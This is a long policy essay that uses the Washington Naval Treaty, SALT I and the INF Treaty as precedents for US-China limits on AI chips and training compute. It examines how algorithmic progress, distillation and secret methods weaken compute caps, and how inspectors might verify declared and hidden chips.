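Kato Kanji was the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert. The delegation's leader, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo (no relation), accepted 60% anyway. He thought that Japan could not win a shipbuilding race against a much richer country and that avoiding war with the United States was the essence of national defence. He also saw that the limits would shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

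In return for the lower ratio, he got a treaty clause that stopped the United States from adding fortifications or naval facilities in the Philippines and Guam, but not in Hawaii. A fleet that has to fight thousands of kilometres from its repair docks is much weaker than its tonnage suggests. Maurer concludes that Japan came away dominant in the western Pacific, and The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* says the same.

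A follower can therefore accept a lower cap if the leader also gives up some of its ability to use its higher one. An AI treaty could try to do this by letting the United States keep more chips but restricting how it used them. However, a promise not to use a model against Chinese networks would be very hard to check, whereas anyone could see whether the Americans were building a dock in Guam.

Kato Kanji never accepted the ratio. He believed a sovereign country had a right to equal arms, so he considered even 70% a concession. On the day Japan agreed to 60%, people saw him in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now". The treaty also forced the navy to cut jobs, and in 1922 the Naval Academy admitted fewer than a fifth as many new students as the year before. Three of the young officers involved in the assassination plot of May 1932 came from the classes most affected.

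Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, and nobody who shared his views had his authority. Kato Kanji gained influence on the naval staff, and a new defence policy that year named the United States as the main enemy of both the army and the navy. The navy asked for 70% again at conferences in Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930. In London it got almost 70% overall but only 60% in the heaviest cruisers. The Americans promised to finish three of theirs late, which kept Japan's actual ratio in that class slightly above 70% until 1936, but many officers still regarded the agreement as a defeat.

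In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling for every navy. The United States and Britain refused, and in December Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired on the last day of 1936.

Asada's account of Japan's withdrawal from the treaty stresses the split inside the navy and resentment over the ratio. Maurer gives more weight to Japan's expansion in China and to the Great Depression, which made Japanese politics more extreme and ended the country's cooperation with Britain and the United States. Resentment alone can't explain the withdrawal, because Japan stayed in the treaty for more than a decade. But when circumstances changed, opponents of cooperation could use the ratio as a grievance that most Japanese understood. A Chinese leader who signed a five-to-one freeze would give his domestic rivals a similar grievance.

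The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* presents the treaty as a warning to Americans. The think tank argues that the other navies had planned around the limits for years, which favoured the country willing to leave. The United States and Britain did rearm slowly in the 1930s. But Japan left openly and with notice, and the United States still had the industry to build far more ships than Japan could. A leader that gives up weapons is in a much better position if it keeps the means to replace them, although its rival may doubt the concession for the same reason.

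### More launchers for the Soviet Union

The interim agreement of May 1972, known as SALT I, put a five-year freeze on the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists the numbers. The United States could keep its 1,054 underground silos for land-based missiles and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The United States could increase its submarine launch tubes from 656 to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by dismantling an older launcher for each one added. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, a Soviet advantage of 38%.

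In the 1972 SALT agreement, the Nixon administration accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because the Soviet Union was building them and the United States was not. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) argues that the alternative was an even larger Soviet advantage. Soviet shipyards were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year, enough to add at least 40 over the agreement's five years. The next American class could not have arrived before 1978 even with maximum effort. The agreement capped the Soviet Union at 62 modern submarines and the United States at 44.

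A freeze restrains whichever country is growing faster. In 1972 that was the country with more launchers, and in AI it would be the country with more chips if the United States kept adding them faster than China.

The United States also had advantages that the agreement did not count. It led in long-range bombers, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes, and it had aircraft and allies close to Soviet territory. Most importantly, it had begun to put several warheads on a single missile, each able to hit a different target. American officials therefore thought it was safe to have fewer launchers.

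Senator Henry Jackson did not think Congress should accept such terms again. He proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, which asked the president to ensure that a future treaty would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Congress passed the amendment, and the administration ended up supporting it, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*. The 1972 numbers did not change, but equal numbers became one of the main American aims in the next round of talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

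Jackson's objection resembles Kato Kanji's, although Jackson came from the richer country. Each man had an opponent in his own government who could reasonably explain why the lower number was safe. But the explanations depended on bases, bombers and warheads, while the public could see that one number was smaller. Negotiators who offered China fewer chips in return for some other advantage would have to expect the same reaction in Beijing, and Americans would object just as strongly to a treaty that gave China more of anything.

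In Vladivostok in 1974, the two governments agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers each. According to the figures they exchanged in 1979, the Soviet Union had 2,504 and would have had to remove 104, while the United States had 2,283 and could have added 117. The ceiling met Jackson's demand, but Firmage and Henry point out that it did not count American aircraft in Europe that could strike the Soviet heartland, or the nuclear forces of Britain and France. Soviet negotiators had tried to include the American aircraft, so they also thought that equal totals hid an imbalance.

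### An equal ceiling of zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 set a ceiling of zero on American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States because it had built more than twice as many, and a limit of zero required each country to give up all its missiles in the class. A ban in the example would likewise take 10 units from the leader and 2 from the follower. Soviet leaders accepted this partly because American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, whereas Soviet missiles of this range could hit American allies but not the United States. By giving up 1,846 missiles, Moscow removed a direct threat to itself. Mikhail Gorbachev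 also wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending.

President Reagan had proposed the ban in November 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds of these missiles in place and the United States had none in Europe. Maurer compares the proposal to Harding's. Both presidents made an offer that would help them win support at home for more weapons if the other side refused, and in both cases the other side eventually accepted something close to it. But the Soviet Union did so only after American missiles had arrived in Europe. Supporters of export controls could cite this as evidence that a rival gives up an advantage only when it faces a real threat. The side with more missiles also made the larger cut, as the United States would have to do under an AI treaty.

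A total ban on a type of missile has two advantages over a ratio. Neither country has to accept a lower number, and inspectors do not have to count, because a single missile is a violation. No government would give up all its AI chips, but a training cap works in much the same way, because it bans every run above its limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the same threshold for every country. The United States would give up more, because it trains more models above the threshold, but neither country would have to accept a lower limit than the other, although their chip stocks would remain unequal.

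### Where the competition went

Every one of these treaties left something out, and governments put their effort there. Hughes tried to prevent this in 1921 by proposing limits on smaller ships as well. The United States and Britain would each have been allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan 270,000 and 54,000 tons. France refused these limits, partly because it had accepted a small battle fleet, and Britain wanted extra cruisers to protect its empire. The final treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and guns of at most eight inches, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have.

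Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard and built cruisers of 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, which Japanese officers began to call semi-capital ships. Japan also built large submarines to attack the American fleet on its way across the Pacific, so that fewer ships would arrive for the main battle. The Geneva conference of 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. In 1930 Kato Kanji pointed out that Japan's heavy cruiser strength was more than 80% of the American figure, although its battleships were held to 60%.

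The treaty also let each power convert two hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both on Hughes's list, and in December 1941 both launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor. The treaty limited total carrier tonnage, but in 1922 few admirals expected carriers to replace the battleship.

The battleship limits still did some good. Maurer judges that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been. The limits held for about 15 years, and for most of that time the powers spent less money and built ships that alarmed their rivals less.

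SALT I left open a more dangerous competition in warheads. The agreement counted launchers, and countries could put newer missiles in them as long as the launchers stayed within certain dimensions. An American silo counted as one launcher whether it held a missile with one warhead or the newer Minuteman III with three. The Poseidon submarine missile typically carried about ten warheads. The United States planned to put it on 31 submarines with 16 tubes each, so 496 launchers could deliver nearly 5,000 warheads.

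The United States had begun deploying these missiles in 1970, before the agreement, which did nothing to slow the race. The Soviet Union deployed its own from the mid-1970s. Its largest missiles could lift more than American ones, and the heaviest type carried up to ten warheads. American officials had accepted fewer launchers because the United States was ahead in warheads. As that lead shrank, the Soviet lead in launchers remained, and many Americans came to fear that Soviet missiles could destroy the American silos in a first strike. The Vladivostok ceiling was meant to address this by limiting each side to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, which still allowed thousands of warheads.

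The same thing could happen with an AI treaty. Washington might accept equal stocks of chips because it expected American companies to keep better algorithms, which a chip count does not include. If Chinese laboratories then learned those algorithms, the United States would lose its advantage but still be bound by the treaty. If the American algorithms stayed ahead, China would remain behind despite having equal stocks.

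### How chips differ from ships and missiles

A battleship has no commercial use, so a country that scraps one loses only naval power and the money it spent on the ship. AI chips do work for businesses, hospitals and researchers, so a country that gave up half of its chips would lose half of that work too. Hughes's 1921 proposal set no limit on naval aircraft, because countries could easily adapt commercial ones for war. AI chips are closer to those aircraft than to battleships. They also belong mostly to private companies, whereas Hughes was offering to give up ships that his own government had ordered and could cancel.

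A chip's use is also harder to identify than a battleship's, because the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Scher and Thiergart consider telling these uses apart one of the main difficulties of verification. They add that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together. An AI treaty would therefore need inspectors inside many data centres, whereas the naval treaty could rely largely on notices about each new ship and on ordinary spying.

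Speed may be the biggest difference between naval limits and AI caps. Under Hughes's proposal, a navy could replace a capital ship when it was 20 years old, and nobody could start a new one for ten years. A ten-year pause in AI that began in 2016 would have started before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Japan's two years' notice gave the other navies time to plan new ships before the limits ended. In two years of AI development, a seven-month lead could disappear or become much larger.

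The difference in speed affects some of the five designs more than others. Under an equal ceiling that lets the follower double its stock, China would need several years to reach the ceiling with its own factories, and the leader would have more chips throughout that time. If the contest were decided in the first two years, the two countries would not have reached equality in time. Equal halving takes effect as soon as both countries switch off their chips, but the leader keeps the same proportional lead. For a follower that most fears the next two years, the number of chips the leader must give up immediately matters more than the balance the two countries may eventually reach.

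A treaty between two countries doesn't limit anyone else. The INF Treaty did not apply to China, which built many missiles of the banned types. American officials cited this, along with a Russian violation, when the United States left the treaty in 2019. AI has fewer competitors near the front. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, another country or company would probably take a couple of years to catch up. An agreement could therefore start with two members, but others would have to accept the limits before they caught up.

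Inspectors can count chips, and developers can add up the operations in a training run. The R Street Institute therefore goes too far when it argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage because a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, does not show how capable it is. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure. The American navy modernised its battleships within the limits, and by the early 1930s many of its officers thought their fleet had become better than Britain's, although the tonnage was the same. British officials complained that some of the changes broke the treaty. But those improvements took years in a dockyard, where foreign naval attachés could notice them, whereas a laboratory can install a better training method overnight without changing its number of chips.

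## How algorithmic progress weakens a compute cap

Researchers account for better training methods by estimating effective compute, the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a new method reaches a given level of ability with a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces what would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method.

A training cap fixes the compute but lets the efficiency grow. If methods become g times as efficient every year, the largest run allowed under a cap of C has, after t years, an effective compute of

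C × g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a cap of 10^25 FLOP allows the equivalent of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP after three years, even if nobody breaks the treaty.

Before AI companies faced any cap, both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms grew. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the effective compute of the largest AI experiments rose about 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Better methods account for a factor of 25, and more and faster hardware for a factor of 300,000. More recently, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

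If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one, so the cap removes about 60% of the doublings. If methods improve tenfold a year, the same cap removes only about 40%.

### How fast methods improve

The most widely cited estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The paper estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The study covers only pre-training, and it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.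 The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low.

An estimate from December 2025 is twice as high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It rates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, and predicts scores from the gap between the two. This makes it possible to compare the compute behind equally able models that never took the same test. The paper's main method gives sixfold algorithmic progress a year, with a range of twofold to 50-fold depending on the family of models. A different regression on the same data gives 20-fold.

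MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published the same month, gives a much higher estimate. At each level of ability, Aaron Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to measure how fast the compute fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 60-fold. He forecast a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between two and 200.

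Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. A developer can catch up with very little compute by training on a stronger model's answers, but this does not help anyone build a model stronger than the best one available. The evidence for catch-up is also noisy. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held, a fivefold improvement each month would compound to about 244 million-fold a year.

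Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a personal essay in the institute's newsletter, reviews these studies and gives a best guess of about tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between two and 50. After two years under a fixed cap, effective compute would have grown fourfold at the bottom of that range and 2,500-fold at the top. Even a rival that verified every operation in the leader's data centres would therefore be uncertain about the leader's effective compute by a factor of about 600.

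### When a capped run matches an uncapped one

Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap of 10^25 FLOP when the largest run so far has used 5 × 10^26, the estimate for Grok 4. The cap allows a fiftieth of that compute, so a permitted run will match the earlier run once methods are 50 times as efficient. The table shows how long this would take at the different estimates of progress, under this cap and under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

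| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Years under a 10^25 cap | Years under a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | just under 1 | 1.5 |

A cap ten times stricter would remain effective for about two years longer if methods improve threefold a year, but for less than seven months longer if they improve 60-fold a year.

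The higher rates fit this example better than the lower ones because the ability already exists when the treaty takes effect. But if a treaty lets both countries keep their old models, delaying copies of those models makes neither country much safer. A rival would worry more about what the leader builds next. At sixfold a year, a permitted run would match Grok 4 after 2.2 years, and after another 2.2 years it would be equivalent to a run with 50 times Grok 4's training compute. Going beyond Grok 4 requires progress in new methods, and the estimates for catching up are weak evidence of how fast that progress will be.

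### Research also needs chips

All these rates come from years when compute was growing quickly. A cap would probably also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. A laboratory barred from running large experiments could not tell which ideas work at large scale.

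Some methods also save proportionally more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of that gain, and most of the rest comes from better balancing model size against the amount of training data.

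If this is right, much of what the yearly estimates count as progress came from using the same few ideas in ever larger runs, and that part would stop when runs stopped growing. If a cap halved the number of efficiency doublings each year, every date in the table would be twice as far away. For the tenfold rate, the wait before a run of 10^25 FLOP could match Grok 4 would grow from 1.7 years to 3.4.

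The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The study also did not test better training data, which the Epoch AI essay considers a main source of recent gains. Companies now filter their data carefully and use other models to write more of it. According to the essay, models improved over the past year although training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs.

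A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further than the experiments, arguing that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared if compute had not become cheaper, because researchers find them by trial and error and tidy up the explanation afterwards. In this view, scarce compute pushes researchers into small adjustments with no lasting value. This is an opinion, and nobody can rerun history to check it, but China provides a partial test.

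Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little compute after Washington restricted chip exports in October 2022. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the American rules. The study does not show that the controls caused this shift in research. If they did, chip scarcity directed researchers towards efficiency, the kind of progress that weakens a cap on training compute.

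How much a cap slows research depends on what it limits. A training cap of 10^25 FLOP still allows unlimited experiments up to that size, so it would hold back only ideas that need larger tests. A stock cap leaves fewer chips for experiments of every size. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggested limiting research directly by requiring American companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use about half for research and training, so the rule would cut that share by 60%. He guesses that progress would slow by 25 to 50%.

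### When AI does the research

Kokotajlo's guess assumes that people do most of the research. If AI systems did it, better methods would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find still better methods. Whether progress would then speed up or die down depends on what economists call the returns to research, r. Each doubling of the total research done on a problem multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

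If r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up when r is above 1. Suppose that AI researchers need a year to double cumulative research, and that efficiency gains let the same chips run proportionally more of them. If r is 1.5, there will be 2.8 times as many researchers at the end of the year. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but they will finish it in eight and a half months, and the one after that in six. If r is 0.5, there will be only 1.4 times as many, and the next doubling will take 17 months.

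Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. According to Epoch AI's essay, they rely on the old figure of threefold progress a year, and using tenfold instead would raise them several times over. They also ignore gains from larger training runs, and correcting for this would lower them. The essay rates a runaway acceleration less likely than its author did before, but still gives a roughly 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. After four months of progress at that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would match Grok 4.

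The question matters more for a training cap than for a stock cap, because a training cap lets a country keep running existing models on all the chips it owns. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that a model able to automate research could drive rapid progress without any large training run. A country that already had such a model when it signed could comply with a training cap and still pull further ahead. However, if it takes runs above the cap to show that new methods work, even a huge number of automated researchers would lack the experiments they needed. Nobody has tested whether such runs are necessary at the scale of today's models.

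### What the count of operations leaves out

Training caps in treaty proposals usually count the operations in post-training, but not how much each one improves the model. In studies that Epoch AI collected, single post-training techniques had the same effect as five to 30 times more training compute. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. Two such tenfold gains, if they combined fully, would equal a 100-fold increase in compute, twice the gap in the example. Companies publish too little about post-training to show how fast it is improving.

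Algorithmic progress weakens a compute cap most for models that anyone can already download. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that outside developers had adapted. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, and the gain was largest for small models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit post-training on old models to 10^23 FLOP, but post-training a small model takes much less.

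A cap on training compute does not limit how much compute a model uses to reason at run time. In the earlier example, the United States had enough chips to run 250,000 copies of a model and China had enough for 50,000. If more reasoning improves the answers, the United States could run 25,000 copies that each spend ten times as much compute on a problem, while China could run 5,000. Even with equal training caps, the United States would get more of these better answers. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor how chips are used if long reasoning makes models dangerous. He adds that the heaviest use may be possible only in large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching.

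A stock cap would limit long reasoning, but it too would weaken as models become cheaper to run. Jin and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper hardware and competition explain part of that fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that, after allowing for both, better methods cut the cost about threefold a year. At that rate, a million chips would do the work of 27 million after three years. The ratio between the computing capacities of two countries with the same methods would not change, but a stock small enough to reassure a rival at signing might not reassure it later.

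Distillation is another way to get around a compute count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with only about 3% of the compute. An inspector who counted only the student's training compute would record less than a thirtieth of the teacher's total. Aguirre's rule would close this gap because it also counts the teacher's compute.

Under a cap, the strongest teacher models would be those trained before the treaty. Developers could use them to train small models that are nearly as capable, with a fraction of the original compute, but would need better methods to surpass them.

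### Secret methods and copied ones

Suppose a cap holds both countries to the same training compute, but American laboratories are seven months ahead in methods and keep them secret. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, American models would be trained with 1.9 times the effective compute of Chinese ones. If it grows tenfold each year, the ratio would be 3.8. Better methods could get around a compute cap much as multiple warheads got around SALT I, which limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

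Even a small American advantage in methods would make a cap less reassuring to China, because China could not see how large the advantage was. Companies can keep a better method secret for months, whereas data centres are hard to hide. A cap would also make such secrets more valuable. A company that can no longer win by buying more chips has more reason to invest in methods and to stop publishing them.

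Copying reduces the advantage the leader gets from better methods. If China learned each American method within three months, a lead in methods would be worth only 1.3 times as much compute if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 1.8 times if they improved tenfold. A country that relies on copying loses little under a cap, because the cap limits the leader's advantage in compute, which the follower cannot copy. The follower would gain if ideas leaked faster than the leader could produce new ones.

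ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it may be the most effective way to slow Chinese AI. He said that some of what Chinese laboratories copy is public, since everyone could see that Anthropic's investment in AI that writes software was paying off. Other ideas leak from American companies, and he assumes that Chinese spies have penetrated all of these companies. He called these thoughts tentative and expected that an American slowdown would let China catch up a little.

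How much China caught up would depend on how much it copied from American laboratories. Suppose China is seven months behind, and American laboratories run at half speed for a year and so make six months' worth of their usual progress. If China depended on them for half of its progress, it would slow by a quarter and make nine months' progress, and the gap would shrink to four months. If it copied everything, it would also make six months' progress and the gap would not change. If it copied nothing, it would make 12 months' progress and end up one month behind.

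Ideas about AI probably flow in both directions between the United States and China. China publishes more AI research than any other country. Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese scientists use Chinese open models at similar rates, and that developers in both countries adopt each other's models. Chinese laboratories could therefore keep improving their methods for some time after American ones slowed down, and American laboratories would learn from them.

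If Kokotajlo is right, a leading state could slow down alone and give up less than its officials fear, but the less it gave up, the less a rival could infer about its motives from the slowdown.

### Lowering the cap every year

Negotiators could keep effective compute constant by lowering the cap as fast as methods improve. If they expected methods to improve by a factor of g each year, an initial cap of C would fall to C/g^t after t years. With threefold yearly progress, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. With tenfold progress, it would fall to 10^22 after three years, and sixteen H100s can complete a run of that size in about a week.

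They would have to choose the rate in advance, and the estimates could easily be wrong. If they assumed that methods would improve threefold a year and the true rate was tenfold, effective compute would still grow 37-fold in three years. If methods improved only twofold a year, the largest permitted run after three years would have less than a third of its original effective compute, and companies would be training worse models than when the treaty began. Regulators could wait for evidence and then adjust the cap, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, but the evidence would come from published models, and a laboratory with a secret method would have good reason to withhold it.

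Lowering the cap on an automatic schedule has a political advantage at any rate of reduction, because both governments would have to agree to stop it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government whose companies had found a better method could let an emergency cut lapse after thirty days. A schedule would be more durable, and therefore more reassuring, although it could also make legislators less willing to ratify the treaty.

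The size of cluster that inspectors may ignore would have to fall as well. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the draft's exemption of 16 H100s would have to shrink to five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After about two and a half years, a single H100 would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think that nobody should want to. Barnett also concludes that limits on compute would probably stop working altogether at some point. A falling cap therefore gains time, and how much depends on the true rate of progress.

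### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues would slow that trend by banning some research. Their draft covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites that inspectors do not watch, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. An international office would label each kind of restricted work as controlled, meaning it could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

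They give three reasons for going this far. Steady algorithmic progress lets developers build more capable AI under any fixed compute threshold. A single discovery can also cut the compute needed without warning, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Finally, someone might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs few chips. Barnett thinks governments would need at least some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

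The approved list of techniques would help inspectors enforce the ban. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body. The list covers how developers prepare data and adjust a finished model, but not prompting or other techniques that leave the model's weights unchanged. Improvements in run-time reasoning could therefore fall outside the list, although the draft's research ban is meant to cover them.

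The list would also give China some protection from a hidden American lead in methods. An American company that found a better technique would have to reveal it to an office that China helps to run, or use it only in runs below 10^22 FLOP. The United States might not accept this, because its companies' discoveries would reach Chinese officials.

Research is much harder to inspect than chips. The draft relies on few people being able to do the research; Scher and colleagues estimate thousands or tens of thousands. Officials from both countries would interview researchers, track who employs them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett points out that researchers could move to a state that did not cooperate, and that a government with a secret military programme would not open it to inspectors. A government without such a programme would have to prove that it had none. If AI systems could do the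 research, tracking people would achieve much less.

The ban would also restrict speech. Scher and colleagues concede that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they point to precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the government restricted the spread of strong encryption until 1996. Courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. Most AI researchers have never worked under rules like these, and their field has grown by publishing its research.

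### More chips or better methods

*AI 2040: Plan A* would let the number of chips grow but hold back algorithmic progress. It would require publication rather than ban it. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, while conversations with customers stayed private. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this openness would help safety researchers, expose dangerous practices and let companies and countries that are behind catch up.

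Compulsory publication should also slow the search for better methods, because a company that has to give its discoveries to competitors has less reason to pay for them. The plan treats this as a benefit. It favors progress that comes from chips, because inspectors can count chips and either side can destroy them if the agreement collapses, whereas nobody can take back a discovery.

Critics of the plan doubt that publishing methods would slow research much. Academics publish for prestige, and a company that let its researchers do the same might attract better ones. Being first with a new method would still be an advantage, even if others could copy it within months. One of the plan's authors has since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Published methods would also help anyone improve a model they had already downloaded, and a government could not make the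 methods secret again.

Some of these critics would make the opposite choice, limiting the supply of chips heavily and letting research continue at the slower pace that scarce chips would impose. One supporter thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. The argument is partly that governments can more easily control chips, chip factories and the machines inside them, because these are physical objects that officials can find. To control methods, officials would have to understand each new paper and decide whether it mattered.

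One critic gives the example of an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about its training data. Academics suspect that the company's model has become more capable than it looks, and write to an American agency with 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time the agency has persuaded the president to call other leaders, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. The critic doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than half. Kokotajlo grants that a plan built on dismantling the chip industry might be as good as his own. But he worries that a hidden stock of chips, which would matter little while chips are plentiful, could become decisive after years of algorithmic progress.

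Under Plan A, the United States might keep a large advantage in chips, but China could count those chips and would know the methods run on them. If chips were scarce and research unrestricted, the two countries could hold equal stocks while the better methods stayed inside American laboratories, and China would have to guess what the American chips could do. A government that fears dominance would probably find the advantage it can measure easier to accept, provided it also had some way to limit how the leader used it. Plan A would require a large concession from Washington, since American companies would have to publish the methods that China now has to copy or steal.

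## Secret breaches and the time left to answer them

A government that relies on counting its rival's chips has to know that it has found them all and that it would learn of a secret training run in time to respond. Suppose the United States could gain a decisive lead ten months after secretly breaking a cap. If Chinese inspectors took eight months to notice and China needed three more to prepare its response, the response would be ready a month too late. A cap therefore reassures a rival only if the rival can detect and answer a breach before the breach succeeds.

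### How inspectors would check a cap

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: checking that known chips are not used for anything forbidden, making sure that new chips go only to known sites, and finding undeclared chips.

To track known chips, each government would first declare what it has and where. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately. Newer chips could also report their location remotely. Servers around the world would send a chip signals, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip was close to the server. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could send signed replies from somewhere else.

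Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. They could ask the owner to log every job, then check the log by rerunning some of them. If the checked jobs account for almost all of the chips' working time, too little remains for a forbidden run. Inspectors would need to rerun the jobs on a computer that both governments trusted, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that needs no mutually trusted chips. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic, and a machine with no outside connection would examine the recording. If inspectors still could not tell what a site was doing, the owner could switch it off, which is much easier to verify.

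New chips are the easiest to track because very few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre, although they would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reports that American officials have already hidden tracking devices in some shipments they suspected would reach China illegally.

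### Chips that nobody has declared

Companies sold millions of AI chips before any government tried to track them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these to their owners, but around a million would remain unaccounted for. Barnett adds that a government expecting a treaty could stockpile chips beforehand and might not let inspectors into military data centres. Even the AI Futures Project's Plan A would leave 1.5% of chips untracked, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). That would be about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips.

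If inspectors missed the same share of chips in each country, China would be more exposed than the United States. Missing 1% of the chips that CSIS projected for the end of 2025 would leave the United States with 143,000 hidden chips and China with 46,000.

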